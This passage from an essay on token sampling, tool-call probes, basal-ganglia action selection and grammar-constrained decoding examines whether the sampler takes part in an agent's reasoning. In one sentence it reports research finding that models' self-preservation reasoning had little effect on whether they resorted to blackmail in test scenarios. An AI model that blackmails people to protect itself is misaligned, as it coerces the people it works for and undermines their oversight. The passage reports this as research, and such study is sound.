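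In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested how individual token choices affected the final answers of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI network that is now long outdated. At each token of an answer, they listed up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. This took about a million tokens per question. They then used a statistical model to detect sudden changes in the distribution of answers. They found at least one in 63% of the questions about joining the last letters of names, 43% of general-knowledge questions, and 27% to 30% of mathematics questions, but none in a simple puzzle about flipping coins.

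In one physics question, the answer depended on the first digit of a number. The token "9", which led to the wrong answer, had a probability of 54%, and "8", which led to the right one, had 29%. A greedy sampler would always choose "9" and get the question wrong. Sometimes the answer depended on a token that seemed unimportant, such as an opening parenthesis.

Bigelow and colleagues contrast this with a person who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel but accidentally says "hole". She will correct herself, whereas a language model may go on to tell a story about a hole. They suggest that people usually plan what they will say, while language models decide as they go.

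Reasoning networks show a similar unevenness. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the AIME mathematics competitions and measured the entropy at over a million tokens. It was below 0.01 at about half of the tokens and above 0.672 at only 20%. (The choice among the web shop's three tools would exceed 0.672 whether entropy is calculated with base-2 or natural logarithms.) The uncertain tokens were often words like "suppose", "since" and "however", which begin or connect steps, while the nearly certain ones mostly finished a word or a formula.

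Wang and colleagues then gave these uncertain tokens, which they call forks, their own temperature. Lowering it hurt accuracy much more than lowering the temperature of the other tokens. Raising it gave much better results than raising the temperature of the other tokens, since the latter could make the text nonsensical. They also trained networks by reinforcement learning on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. A 32-billion-parameter network trained this way scored 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025 than one trained on all tokens. An 8-billion-parameter network scored about the same with either method.

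This is good evidence that the reasoning depends on how the sampler treats a minority of tokens. It doesn't show that every uncertain token is a fork in Bigelow and colleagues' sense, because a draw between "but" and "however" has high entropy but may not change what follows.

Two later studies come closer to separating these cases by resampling whole sentences. *Thought Anchors* (2025) distinguishes sentences that set a plan from calculations that the answer needs but that earlier text already made inevitable. *Thought Branches* (2025) adds a measure called resilience, which is how many times one must resample before a piece of content stops reappearing. If the agent's plan to check the page offset returns after nearly every deletion, the draw that first produced it wasn't decisive. The same study found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether models resorted to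 blackmail in test scenarios, although someone reading a single transcript might well have taken them for the motive.

### Different draws in coding agents

For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs for each combination of network, harness and temperature. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions. The first difference did not necessarily decide the outcome, since two runs may begin with different greetings but reach different solutions because of a later difference.

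The effect of temperature is more informative. In a minimal harness, a network called DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2, a larger network, did essentially the same at both temperatures tested, solving 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at zero.

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration makes DeepSWE-preview better at solving problems. It is also possible that greedy choice makes this network repeat itself, or that its training fitted it to random draws. On any of these explanations, 11 points of its performance depended on the sampler's setting. For Devstral-2, the sampler still had to select every token, but it made little difference whether it did so greedily or with a small amount of noise. (Even at zero, runs varied, probably because of rounding on the servers and differences in the agents' working environments.)

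### Decisions that form before the words

If the network makes a decision before the first token is sampled, later draws can't have made it. For example, Claude's "rabbit" feature was active before the rhyming line began. Several studies from 2026 look for similar early decisions about tool use.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal values of two open reasoning networks, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before each network produced its first reasoning token. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from these values whether the network would eventually call a tool. The best probes scored an AUROC over 0.90 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) in all four combinations of network and test, and over 0.95 in three.

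The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time. That is well above chance, but the reasoning could still have changed the outcome in up to a fifth of cases. The early signal may also reflect the question more than a decision. For example, if none of the available tools fits the request, a probe that detects the mismatch can predict that the network won't call one.

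To test whether the signal has any effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the network's internal values for cases with a tool call and subtracted the average for cases without one. They then added multiples of this difference to the internal values while the network ran. At the strongest settings with reasoning switched on, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the network, the test and the direction. Adding an unrelated difference of similar size reversed none. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. With the added values, it generated reasoning that led to a call setting the volume to 100.

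So the signal does influence decisions. But because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the values throughout the reasoning, not just before it, the experiment can't show that the network's state at the start is enough to determine the decision.

Other results suggest that recognizing the need for a tool is different from deciding to use it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) read the need for a tool from six networks before they generated anything, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96, even for Llama networks that failed to act on the need. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained separate probes for the need and for the actual call. The probes for the call reached a correlation of 0.4 or more in the majority of layers and positions. That is clearly better than chance, but if calls and non-calls were equally common, a probe with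 a correlation of 0.4 could be right only 70% of the time.

*Why2Speak* (2026) studies networks that must decide whether to intervene in a situation. Before the reasoning begins, a probe can identify which of five kinds of situation the network faces about 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's accuracy falls to about 34%. *Why2Speak* interprets this as the network recognising the situation at once and using the reasoning to work out what to do about it.

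These findings don't necessarily conflict with the forking tokens, because they involve different kinds of decisions. A good reader can often tell from the request alone whether to use a tool, but can't tell the final order of the cups after 1,000 swaps just by reading the request. Most tasks for a coding agent probably include decisions of both kinds.

### Four descriptions of the same draw

One description is that the network chooses an action and the sampler executes that choice. This fits best when repeated draws from the same context almost always lead to the same action. If 98 of 100 runs call a tool, each draw adds on average only about 0.14 bits of information about whether to call one. The probe results support this description for many decisions about tools. It doesn't fit the case in which the sampler returned run_tests, because the network had given read_file nearly twice the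 probability. If the network had already chosen, its choice would have been read_file, which the sampler didn't return.

Another view is that the sampler only breaks ties, like a shopper who takes one of two identical tins of soup. This fits the example from Yuan and colleagues in which two words had probabilities of 46.64% and 46.65%. When the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.30, the view depends on the further assumption that they don't rank the tools by merit. Shiller's point about libertarian and socialist texts supports this assumption for a network that has only been through pretraining. It is harder to say whether it holds after reinforcement learning. If training fully maximised the expected score, several tools would keep a positive probability only if they were equally good, so the sampler would still only break ties. Real training stops well before that and often penalises large changes,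 so a tool with a probability of 0.15 can be worse than the alternatives.

The choice of run_tests is best described as one the network and sampler made together. The network narrowed 100,000 tokens to three and weighted them, and the sampler picked one of the three. Neither could have produced the tool call alone. DeepSWE-preview's 11 points and Simmons's coin support this reading, since in both cases the same network behaves differently with different samplers. A rough similarity to animal brains, where separate circuits help select among competing actions, also supports it. When the network gives one token a probability of 0.999, the sampler still contributes, but so little that crediting the network alone does little harm.

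If Keshet is right, none of these descriptions is literally true, because nothing in the agent chooses. Forking tokens and probes are not evidence against him, because they show what determines an outcome, while he argues that choice requires commitment and ownership. But a machine can select things without choosing them, as a coin sorter does, so someone who accepts his argument can replace "choose" with "select" in the other three descriptions and still ask which is correct.

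In the noise formulation, the sampler's rule is to take the largest noisy score, and it operates at every step of the chain. The number 0.62 is only an input to the draw, and another number would have done as well. Noise in general can still have a function, even though no particular number does. DeepSWE-preview may solve more tasks with random draws because they keep it from repeating itself, but nobody could explain a successful repair by pointing out that the generator produced 0.62.

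## Action selection in the basal ganglia as a precedent

In animal brains, too, the structures that produce possible actions may be separate from the one that selects among them. If that selector counts as part of how an animal chooses, then being separate from the model is not enough reason to exclude a sampler from an agent's reasoning.

### Feeding, drinking and escape

An animal can be hungry, thirsty and frightened at the same time, but it has only one set of legs to respond with. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, call this a selection problem, which arises whenever several systems compete for something they can't all use at once. They propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, evolved to solve it.

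In their account, each behaviour has a salience, or urgency, that depends on factors such as nearby food and the body's energy reserves. The most salient behaviour should win quickly, without interference from the others. A selector also has to prevent dithering, in which an animal alternates between single bites and sips because meeting either need slightly makes the other more pressing. It can do this by giving the current winner extra support.

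One argument for a central selector is that it needs fewer connections. If each of n behaviours inhibits all the others directly, they need n(n − 1) connections, but if each has one connection to a central selector and one back, they need only 2n. For ten behaviours, that is 90 connections against 20. Redgrave and colleagues expect that many brain circuits outside the basal ganglia also select, without any part that we could identify as the switch.

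### How the circuit releases an action

The basal ganglia's output neurons fire constantly, at about 60 spikes per second in primates, according to Humphries and Gurney's *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*. They inhibit the centres that control movement, so an action can go ahead only when this inhibition stops. Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* that all vertebrates share this basic organisation.

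On the selection account, the circuit works as follows:

1. Cortical areas and other structures that can produce actions send signals to the movement centres and copies of them to the basal ganglia.
2. In the striatum, the largest part of the basal ganglia, the neurons for each action inhibit the output neurons for the same action.
3. The subthalamic nucleus, a much smaller part, receives signals for all the actions and excites all the output neurons.
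4. For the best-supported action, inhibition outweighs excitation, so its output neurons slow down or stop and the movement goes ahead. The other actions stay blocked.

*A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, 2001) turned this scheme into a mathematical model. When a more urgent action becomes available, the subthalamic nucleus excites all the output neurons more strongly, which cancels the current action, while the striatum releases the new one.

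More candidate actions also mean more excitation, which could eventually block all of them. In the model, the globus pallidus prevents this. The subthalamic nucleus excites the globus pallidus, which inhibits the subthalamic nucleus in return. This feedback keeps the excitation within a workable range.

The model shows that this wiring could select actions, but not that it does so in a living brain. Humphries and Gurney say they knew from the outset that the model was flawed, and that it should be judged by whether it was useful.

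### When to stop weighing the evidence

The evidence for an action is often noisy, so an animal that acts at once makes mistakes, while one that waits loses time. Bogacz and Gurney (2007), in *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*, argue that the circuit could handle this trade-off almost as well as any procedure can. If y_i is the accumulated and suitably scaled evidence for action i, the probability that i is the best-supported action is

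P_i = exp(y_i) / Σ_k exp(y_k)

The rule is to act as soon as one of these probabilities passes a threshold. Statisticians call this the multihypothesis sequential probability ratio test. As the permitted error rate approaches zero, no other test reaches a decision faster on average.

Taking the negative logarithm gives the activity of the output neurons for action i:

−ln P_i = −y_i + ln Σ_k exp(y_k)

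The term −y_i corresponds to inhibition from the striatum, and the sum over all actions corresponds to excitation from the subthalamic nucleus. The interaction between the subthalamic nucleus and the globus pallidus produces the logarithm.

Suppose the threshold probability is 0.9, so the circuit releases an action when its output falls below about 0.11. If the evidence for three actions is 4, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.94 and an output of 0.07, so the circuit releases it. If the evidence for the second action rises to 4, the first action's probability falls to 0.50 and its output rises to 0.70. Although the evidence for the first action hasn't changed, the circuit now releases neither, so conflict between good options delays the decision.

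Bogacz and Gurney simulated choices among ten actions with a 1% error rate. A simplified version of their circuit took 545 milliseconds with its best settings and 607 with its default ones. A model in which the actions inhibit one another took 628, and one in which each action simply races to a threshold took 676. Their equations also predicted that the firing rate of subthalamic neurons would grow exponentially with their input, which is unusual for neurons, and published recordings fit this prediction well.

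The formula for P_i is softmax again, but the circuit waits until one of these probabilities is high enough instead of drawing an action from them at random. A sampler, by contrast, has to return a token after every forward pass, even if the best candidate has a probability of only 0.30.

### Selecting thoughts as well as movements

The basal ganglia also form loops with parts of the frontal cortex that don't control movement, and LibreTexts' *Basal Ganglia Action Selection and Reinforcement Learning* describes them as performing the same kind of selection there. The comparison may therefore still help with a chain of reasoning, even though reasoning can seem very different from eating or running.

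O'Reilly and Frank (2006) modelled how this could happen in working memory, the information a person keeps in mind for a short time. In one of their tasks, digits and letters appear one by one. If the latest digit was a 1, the target is an A followed by an X; if it was a 2, the target is a B followed by a Y. The model has to keep the digit in memory while it replaces the letters. Its basal ganglia act as a gate that controls when the prefrontal cortex stores something new, and reward signals train the gate.

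Stocco, Lebiere and Anderson (2010) gave the basal ganglia a wider role. In their model, the basal ganglia route information from one cortical area to another when certain conditions hold, much like an if-then rule in a program.

Sampling within a chain of reasoning is more like this gating than like the release of a movement, because each sampled token enters the context and influences every later prediction. However, these two accounts are models, and experiments that disturb the circuit mostly concern movements and simple choices.

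### Disturbing the circuit

In experiments that Redgrave and colleagues describe, researchers injected a drug into an output structure of rats' basal ganglia to stop it from inhibiting a movement centre. The rats seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and trying to bite it. They still coordinated their heads and mouths without difficulty. The basal ganglia's output therefore affects whether this movement happens, but other circuits control how the rats perform it.

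A rat still eats, grooms and defends itself after its cortex is removed, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours.

The best-known human evidence comes from *Hold your horses* (Frank, Samanta and colleagues, 2007), which studied people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in the subthalamic nucleus. Stimulation through these electrodes greatly improves movement, and researchers can switch it off for comparison.

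The participants chose between options that led to reward with different probabilities. In a high-conflict pair, both probabilities were high, for example 80% and 70%. According to the review *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (2013), healthy older people, patients without implants and patients with their stimulators off all took longer to choose in high-conflict pairs than in low-conflict ones. With their stimulators on, patients chose faster in high-conflict pairs than in low-conflict ones. Their medication did not cause this effect.

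This is what we would expect if the subthalamic nucleus delays a decision when two options are both attractive. Later results are less consistent. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (2020) reviews four studies of high-conflict choices, with a total of 65 patients. It concludes that stimulation impairs impulse control under conflict, although not every study found a significant effect.

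*In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* (2024) tested 20 patients with and without each treatment. The two treatments together made patients more impulsive in a task that required them to hold back responses (p = 0.036). Neither treatment affected impulsivity in tasks about gathering evidence or waiting for a larger reward. With only 20 patients, the study could have missed modest effects.

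Impulse control disorders also become less common after this surgery, as *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (2024) reports, so "impulsivity" probably covers several different things. The evidence is fairly good for an effect on the timing of some decisions, but much weaker for an effect on which option a patient prefers.

### Urgency instead of selection

David Thura and Paul Cisek think that the cortex picks the option and the basal ganglia mainly contribute timing. They test this with a task described in *Context-Dependent Urgency Influences Speed–Accuracy Trade-Offs in Decision-Making and Movement Execution* (Thura, Cos and colleagues, 2014). A monkey watches 15 small markers on a screen jump, one every 200 milliseconds, to either of two targets. It has to guess which target will end up with more markers, and can answer at any time. Researchers can calculate how strong the evidence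 is at each moment and compare it with brain activity.

In 2017, Thura and Cisek reported that while monkeys were choosing between two targets, activity in the motor areas of the cortex followed the evidence for each target. Activity in the globus pallidus instead reflected a growing urgency to commit, and showed which target the monkey had picked only at about the time of commitment. Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019), in *The Urge to Decide and Act*, propose that the same urgency signal affects how soon an animal commits to an action and how vigorously it then moves.

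A signal that favours neither target can still change which one the monkey picks. After five jumps, the left target may lead by four tokens to one but finish behind by seven to eight. A monkey in a hurry would pick left, but a more patient one would pick right.

Newer findings don't fit either account neatly. *Parallel basal ganglia and frontal cortical outputs differentially encode context-dependent evaluation* (Yoshida, Krauzlis and Hikosaka, 2026) reports recordings from monkeys that saw several options in turn and could accept or reject each one. Neurons in the basal ganglia's output mainly reflected how an option ranked among those available in that scene. Neurons in the frontal eye field, a cortical area that helps control eye movements, reflected whether the monkey accepted the option. So the basal ganglia's output carries information about particular options, which a pure urgency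 signal would not, but the commitment was clearer in the cortex. Recordings alone can't show which of the two areas causes the choice.

Other work questions whether basal ganglia output is a simple gate. *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* (2026) argues that a binary go/no-go signal is hard to reconcile with the continuous control that skilled movements need. *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* (2025) adds that the output structures are far smaller than their input and target areas, and that merely pausing the inhibition they exert can convey little information.

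Surgical evidence also casts doubt on the idea that the basal ganglia select actions. Doctors treat some movement disorders by destroying or disrupting one of the basal ganglia's main output structures, yet according to *The globus pallidus pars interna in goal oriented and routine behaviors*, no such treatment has led to reports of severe impairment in goal-directed or automatic movement. That would be surprising if all actions had to pass through this structure. The basal ganglia clearly influence choices, but whether they select the winning option is uncertain.

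### The argument from precedent

If the selection account is right, we can argue as follows:

1. The basal ganglia select among possible actions that other structures generate.
2. We count the basal ganglia as part of the mechanism by which an animal chooses.
3. So a selector can be part of the mechanism that chooses even if it is separate from whatever generates the options.
4. The sampler's separation from the network is therefore not enough to exclude it from the agent's reasoning.

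The basal ganglia count as part of the system that makes an animal's choices because of what they do when the animal chooses. Being inside the animal is not enough, since the kidneys are inside it too and nobody thinks they take part in choosing between food and water.

The precedent also weakens the argument from replaceability. Shiller leaves the sampler out of the mind partly because engineers can replace it without changing the network. Redgrave and colleagues consider a separate selector advantageous partly because evolution can modify it without disturbing the circuits that control each action. This reply only partly succeeds, because evolution modifies a selector over many generations, while an engineer can replace a sampler halfway through a sentence.

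If the urgency account is right, the argument's first premise is false. The brain areas that represent the options would also select among them, so there would be no separate selector to serve as a precedent. The basal ganglia would still be a separate structure that helps determine when an animal commits to an option, and so sometimes which option it chooses. They would therefore be a precedent for control code that sets how long an agent deliberates, rather than for code that picks tokens.

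### How far the analogy goes

Even on the selection account, the argument only removes an objection to including the sampler. Whether the precedent also gives us a reason to include it depends on how similar the sampler is to the basal ganglia. The table compares the basal ganglia with an ordinary sampler, whose settings stay fixed, and with a selector trained to fit a network.

| Feature | Basal ganglia | Fixed sampler | Learned selector |
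|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from reward | Yes | No | In some cases |
| Responds to context | Yes | Only through the network's scores | Yes, if it reads the network's internal state |
| Affects what generates the options | Yes, through loops back to the cortex | Yes, through the next input | Yes, through the next input |
| Uses randomness | Noisy signals, but no known separate draw | A new random number for each draw, unless it is greedy | Often a random draw with learned settings |

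Learning is the clearest difference between the basal ganglia and a sampler. Humphries and Gurney describe models in which dopamine signals change the connections from the cortex to the striatum according to whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, so an animal's selector comes to reflect what has worked for that animal. A fixed sampler does not change however many repairs succeed, although reinforcement learning may have adapted the network to it.

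The striatum receives signals from nearly the whole cortex and from areas involved in emotion and memory, while a sampler receives only scores. But the difference is smaller in Bogacz and Gurney's model, where the cortex has already condensed the evidence into one number for each action and the basal ganglia only compare these numbers. If that is enough for a biological selector, a sampler can't be excluded from the reasoning system just because it has no information about the failing test. Redgrave and colleagues think the real striatum probably also receives information about the situation directly, which would weaken the case for including the sampler.

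A fixed sampler compares well with the basal ganglia on feedback. In the model by Redgrave and colleagues, the basal ganglia strengthen support for the winning action and weaken it for the others, which prevents dithering. A sampled token has at least as much influence on what the network does next. But the brain's feedback can act during the competition, while the sampled token reaches the network only after the draw.

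Randomness also has a different role in the two systems. In Bogacz and Gurney's model, noise enters with the evidence, and gathering evidence for longer reduces its effect. Over four times as long, the difference between the best action and the others grows fourfold on average, while the noise only doubles. A sampler adds noise on purpose after the network has finished its prediction, and nothing averages it out before the token is chosen. Variability can still be useful to an animal. Humphries and Gurney mention a model by Gilbertson and Steele in which dopamine helps the basal ganglia balance exploring new actions against repeating ones that have worked. Engineers give a similar reason for drawing tokens at random.

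The precedent supports only the modest conclusion that a fixed sampler isn't excluded from the reasoning system just because it is separate from the model or has no access to the task. The sampler still lacks the learned priorities that make it natural to count the basal ganglia as part of how an animal chooses. Any case for including it therefore has to rest on what it does in the agent, such as keeping a chain of reasoning going or preventing repetition.

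The basal ganglia are a stronger precedent for a selector that learned from reward how to respond to different contexts. If an agent had a module that learned from thousands of repairs to favour running the tests before editing, it would be arbitrary to count the basal ganglia as part of an animal's choosing but exclude the module only because it is stored in a separate file.

The modules that Wang and colleagues trained are a less direct match, because they only set the temperature and the cut-off for each token, and a random draw then picks the token. They resemble the basal ganglia of the urgency account more than those of the selection account, since they adjust how the system settles on an option without favouring a particular one. So the precedent gives some support for counting them as part of the reasoning system even if Thura and Cisek are right, but it doesn't extend to the random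 number generator that makes the draw.

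## Grammars and token masks: shaping a thought or censoring it

The basal ganglia keep most actions blocked while they release one. In an agent, a token mask similarly blocks tokens before the sampler picks one. The mask may only stop the agent from outputting something the network has already computed, or it may change what the network computes next.

### From a grammar to a list of allowed tokens

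Engineers usually write the rule for a mask as a grammar, which is a set of rules that generates every permitted text and no others. Leaving out the arguments, this grammar generates calls to two tools:

call → { "tool": name }

name → "read_file" | "run_tests"

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes an incremental parser that reads the text generated so far and returns the tokens that may come next. After the colon, the parser allows only the two tool names. For this grammar, it needs only a fixed number of states, like the turnstile. A grammar with nested brackets also requires a stack. The parser adds an entry for each opening bracket, removes one for each closing bracket, and lets the text end only when the stack is empty.

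Tokens don't correspond neatly to the symbols of a grammar. One token may be a third of a tool name, and another may combine a quotation mark with a closing bracket. The code must therefore check which of perhaps 100,000 tokens fit the parser's current state. Doing this from scratch at every step would be slow, so engineers do much of the work in advance. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) precomputes which sequences of grammar symbols the tokens can produce. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) proves that the parser stacks that accept a given token form a regular language, so a machine with a fixed number of states can classify the stacks and look up a precomputed mask. With this method, generation is almost as fast as without a grammar.

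Let m(x) be 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one. The sampler then draws from

p′(x) = m(x) p(x) / Z, with Z = Σ_y m(y) p(y)

Z is the total probability that the network gave to the allowed tokens. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to one.

### A mask on edit_file

Suppose the developer of the web-shop agent adds a rule that the agent may not edit a file before reading it. At the start of the repair, the grammar leaves out edit_file, so Z is 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85. The probability of read_file rises to 0.55/0.85 = 0.65 and that of run_tests to 0.35.

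Top-p sampling with p = 0.8 gives the same two probabilities, so the random numbers 0.91 and 0.62 again lead to run_tests and read_file, respectively. Without the mask, 0.62 led to run_tests, so the mask also changes a draw that would not have selected an edit.

Top-p dropped edit_file because the network considered it the least likely, whereas the mask would drop it even at a probability of 0.95.

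### How masking token by token distorts the choice

A mask checks only whether some valid ending exists, not how probable that ending is. This matters when a tool name has more than one token. Suppose the network gives "run" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "read" 0.1. After "read", it always continues with "_file". After "run", it gives "_build" a probability of 0.99 and "_tests" 0.01, but this agent has no tool called run_build.

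The mask allows "run" because run_tests exists. It then forbids "_build", which leaves only "_tests". The agent runs the tests 90% of the time, although the network gave that call a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

We could instead take the network's own probabilities for complete calls, discard the invalid calls, and rescale the rest. The valid calls total 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109, so run_tests gets 0.009/0.109, or about 8%.

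| Complete call | Network alone | Masked token by token | Restricted to valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| run_build (no such tool) | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| run_tests | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| read_file | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The third column is each call's original probability divided by the value of Z at every step leading to it. These values are 1 and 0.01 for run_tests, and 1 and 1 for read_file. In the fourth column, both original probabilities are divided by 0.109, which preserves their ratio.

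Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the distortion with a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1. They asked the network Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. Its output ended in 1 about 90% of the time without a mask and 30% of the time with one. Whenever the first digit was 0, the mask forced four more zeros. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes the case where the network assigns every binary string the same probability. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

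Speculative decoding doesn't remove the distortion. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a standard speculative decoder with a grammar reproduces the distorted token-by-token probabilities.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues call the task of sampling from the fourth column grammar-aligned decoding. It requires weighting each token by the chance that the network, left to itself, would go on to a valid ending:

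q(x | text so far) ∝ p(x | text so far) · c(text so far, x)

The expected future grammaticality, c, is 0.01 after "run" and 1 after "read". Ordinary masking replaces every c above zero with 1.

The simplest way to get the right distribution is to let the network generate text without constraints and start again whenever the result is invalid. In the example this takes about nine attempts on average (1/0.109), but with a strict grammar and a long text it could take millions. Calculating c exactly is also impractical in general, because c depends on everything the network might generate next.

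Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from earlier attempts. It starts as ordinary masking, with c set to 1 after both "run" and "read". If the first attempt produces run_tests, the code records that 0.99 of the probability after "run" went to an invalid token and lowers c there to 0.01. On the next attempt, "run" has a weight of 0.009 and "read" has a weight of 0.1. These weights are already correct, but longer texts have many more branches to explore.

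Park and colleagues tested ASAp with the network Mistral-7B on 36 problems, drawing 2,000 samples for each. On the 30 program-writing problems, ASAp generally came closer to the target distribution than masking did, though on some it had hardly improved after all 2,000 samples. The two methods solved about the same set of problems. On one problem, 1,588 samples were correct with ASAp and 12 with masking, but on another, 69 were correct with ASAp and 363 with masking. ASAp can do worse because grammar-aligned decoding preserves the relative probabilities the network assigns to valid texts, and the network can assign a higher probability to a wrong answer than to a correct one.

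*GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt the network to its grammar instead of changing the sampling. This improved masked greedy output by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three network sizes. Adapting the network to the grammar doesn't make the grammar part of what thinks, just as a pianist's adapting to her piano doesn't make the piano part of her mind.

### Do format rules harm reasoning?

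The dispute began when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested now outdated networks, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on arithmetic word problems, puzzles about shuffled objects, and joining the last letters of several names. Results were usually worst in JSON mode, which forces the output into a common data format. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the word problems was 94.6% in ordinary language and 87.0% in JSON mode. On classification tasks, such as picking one of 49 diagnoses, JSON mode often did as well or better.

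The order of the output weakens the conclusion that the mask caused the harm. On the last-letter task, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasons, so the network had to answer without any intermediate tokens, just as when it has to name the final order of the cups in one go.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that develops software for structured output. Castillo wrote in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* that Kurt had shown the results for Llama 3 8B came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of another language model to extract the answers. Castillo found this compelling but, as his title suggests, didn't think it settled the matter.

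Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved in *CRANE* that some grammars limit what an agent can work out. If a grammar allows only a fixed, finite set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", the network has a fixed number of forward passes, however long the question. The whole calculation then stays within TC0, as a single forward pass does. Deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets is probably outside TC0. The remedy is to add grammar rules that let the network write its working before the answer.

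Their method, CRANE, does this by switching the mask on when the network writes an opening marker such as << and off at the closing marker. They tested it on word problems with symbols in place of numbers. The table shows accuracy for three of their nine networks.

| Network | Answer only, no mask | Whole output masked | Free reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
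| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

The first two columns are the fairest test of the mask, because neither asked the network to reason first. Across the nine networks, the mask raised accuracy slightly in seven, made no difference in one and lowered it by a point in one. The fully masked networks lacked written reasoning before the answer.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with a token mask. They tested six open networks of 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using four formats. The request alone lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered them by 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of network, task and format that showed a significant effect, 36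 already showed it with the request alone. Letting the network answer freely and then reformat its answer significantly improved scores in 42 of 72 combinations and worsened them in two.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, performed almost as well when asked for a specific format as they did without one, and sometimes better. These are small or fast models, so their results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

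Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that masks don't harm performance at all if the prompt and required format stay the same. Their proof holds the reasoning fixed and covers only the answer. Masking divides the probability of a valid answer by values of Z, each at most 1, so the probability of the right answer can't fall.

The distortion in the tool example doesn't contradict this. If read_file is the right call, its probability is 0.10 with or without the mask, so the mask does no harm, although grammar-aligned decoding would raise that probability to 0.92.

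The proof doesn't cover masks applied to the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues say the effect of those masks can't be predicted in general. Differences in scoring also explain part of their disagreement with Lee and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it can't be extracted in the required format, so a mask improves the score just by making answers extractable. Lee and colleagues also search badly formatted responses for the answer. In their tests, masks raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

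### Masking the answer, the working or a single word

A token mask can change an agent's thought, rather than just censor it, only if the forbidden token would have fed into later steps. If no steps follow, the mask can only change what the agent expresses.

The clearest case is a mask applied only to the final answer. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on the last-letter task, one network reasoned freely and a second extracted the answer from its text, with a mask that required exactly four letters. Accuracy rose by 2.8 to 5.8 points for all six reasoning networks, although the mask cannot have changed their reasoning, which was already finished.

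*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) lets a network reason until it produces a trigger token, and then switches the mask on. When the trigger came too early, accuracy on word problems fell by over 30%, because the mask cut the reasoning short. Triggering the mask only on the token that normally ends the output largely avoided this.

An agent often keeps working on a task after a chain of reasoning ends. The mask on edit_file acts after the network has written out its reasoning, so it doesn't alter the chain that led to the tool call. But it makes the agent run the tests instead of editing, so the next chain begins with a test report. The mask therefore censors the first chain of reasoning and also redirects the task as a whole.

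A mask on a network's working is different, because each token it changes becomes input for later predictions. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that small networks may need to write down partial sums, and that a rigid format can force these into fields designed for other software, which may lead to a correctly formatted but wrong answer. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a mask on a network's review of its own work lowered accuracy from 50% to 38%. With the mask, 23 answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059).

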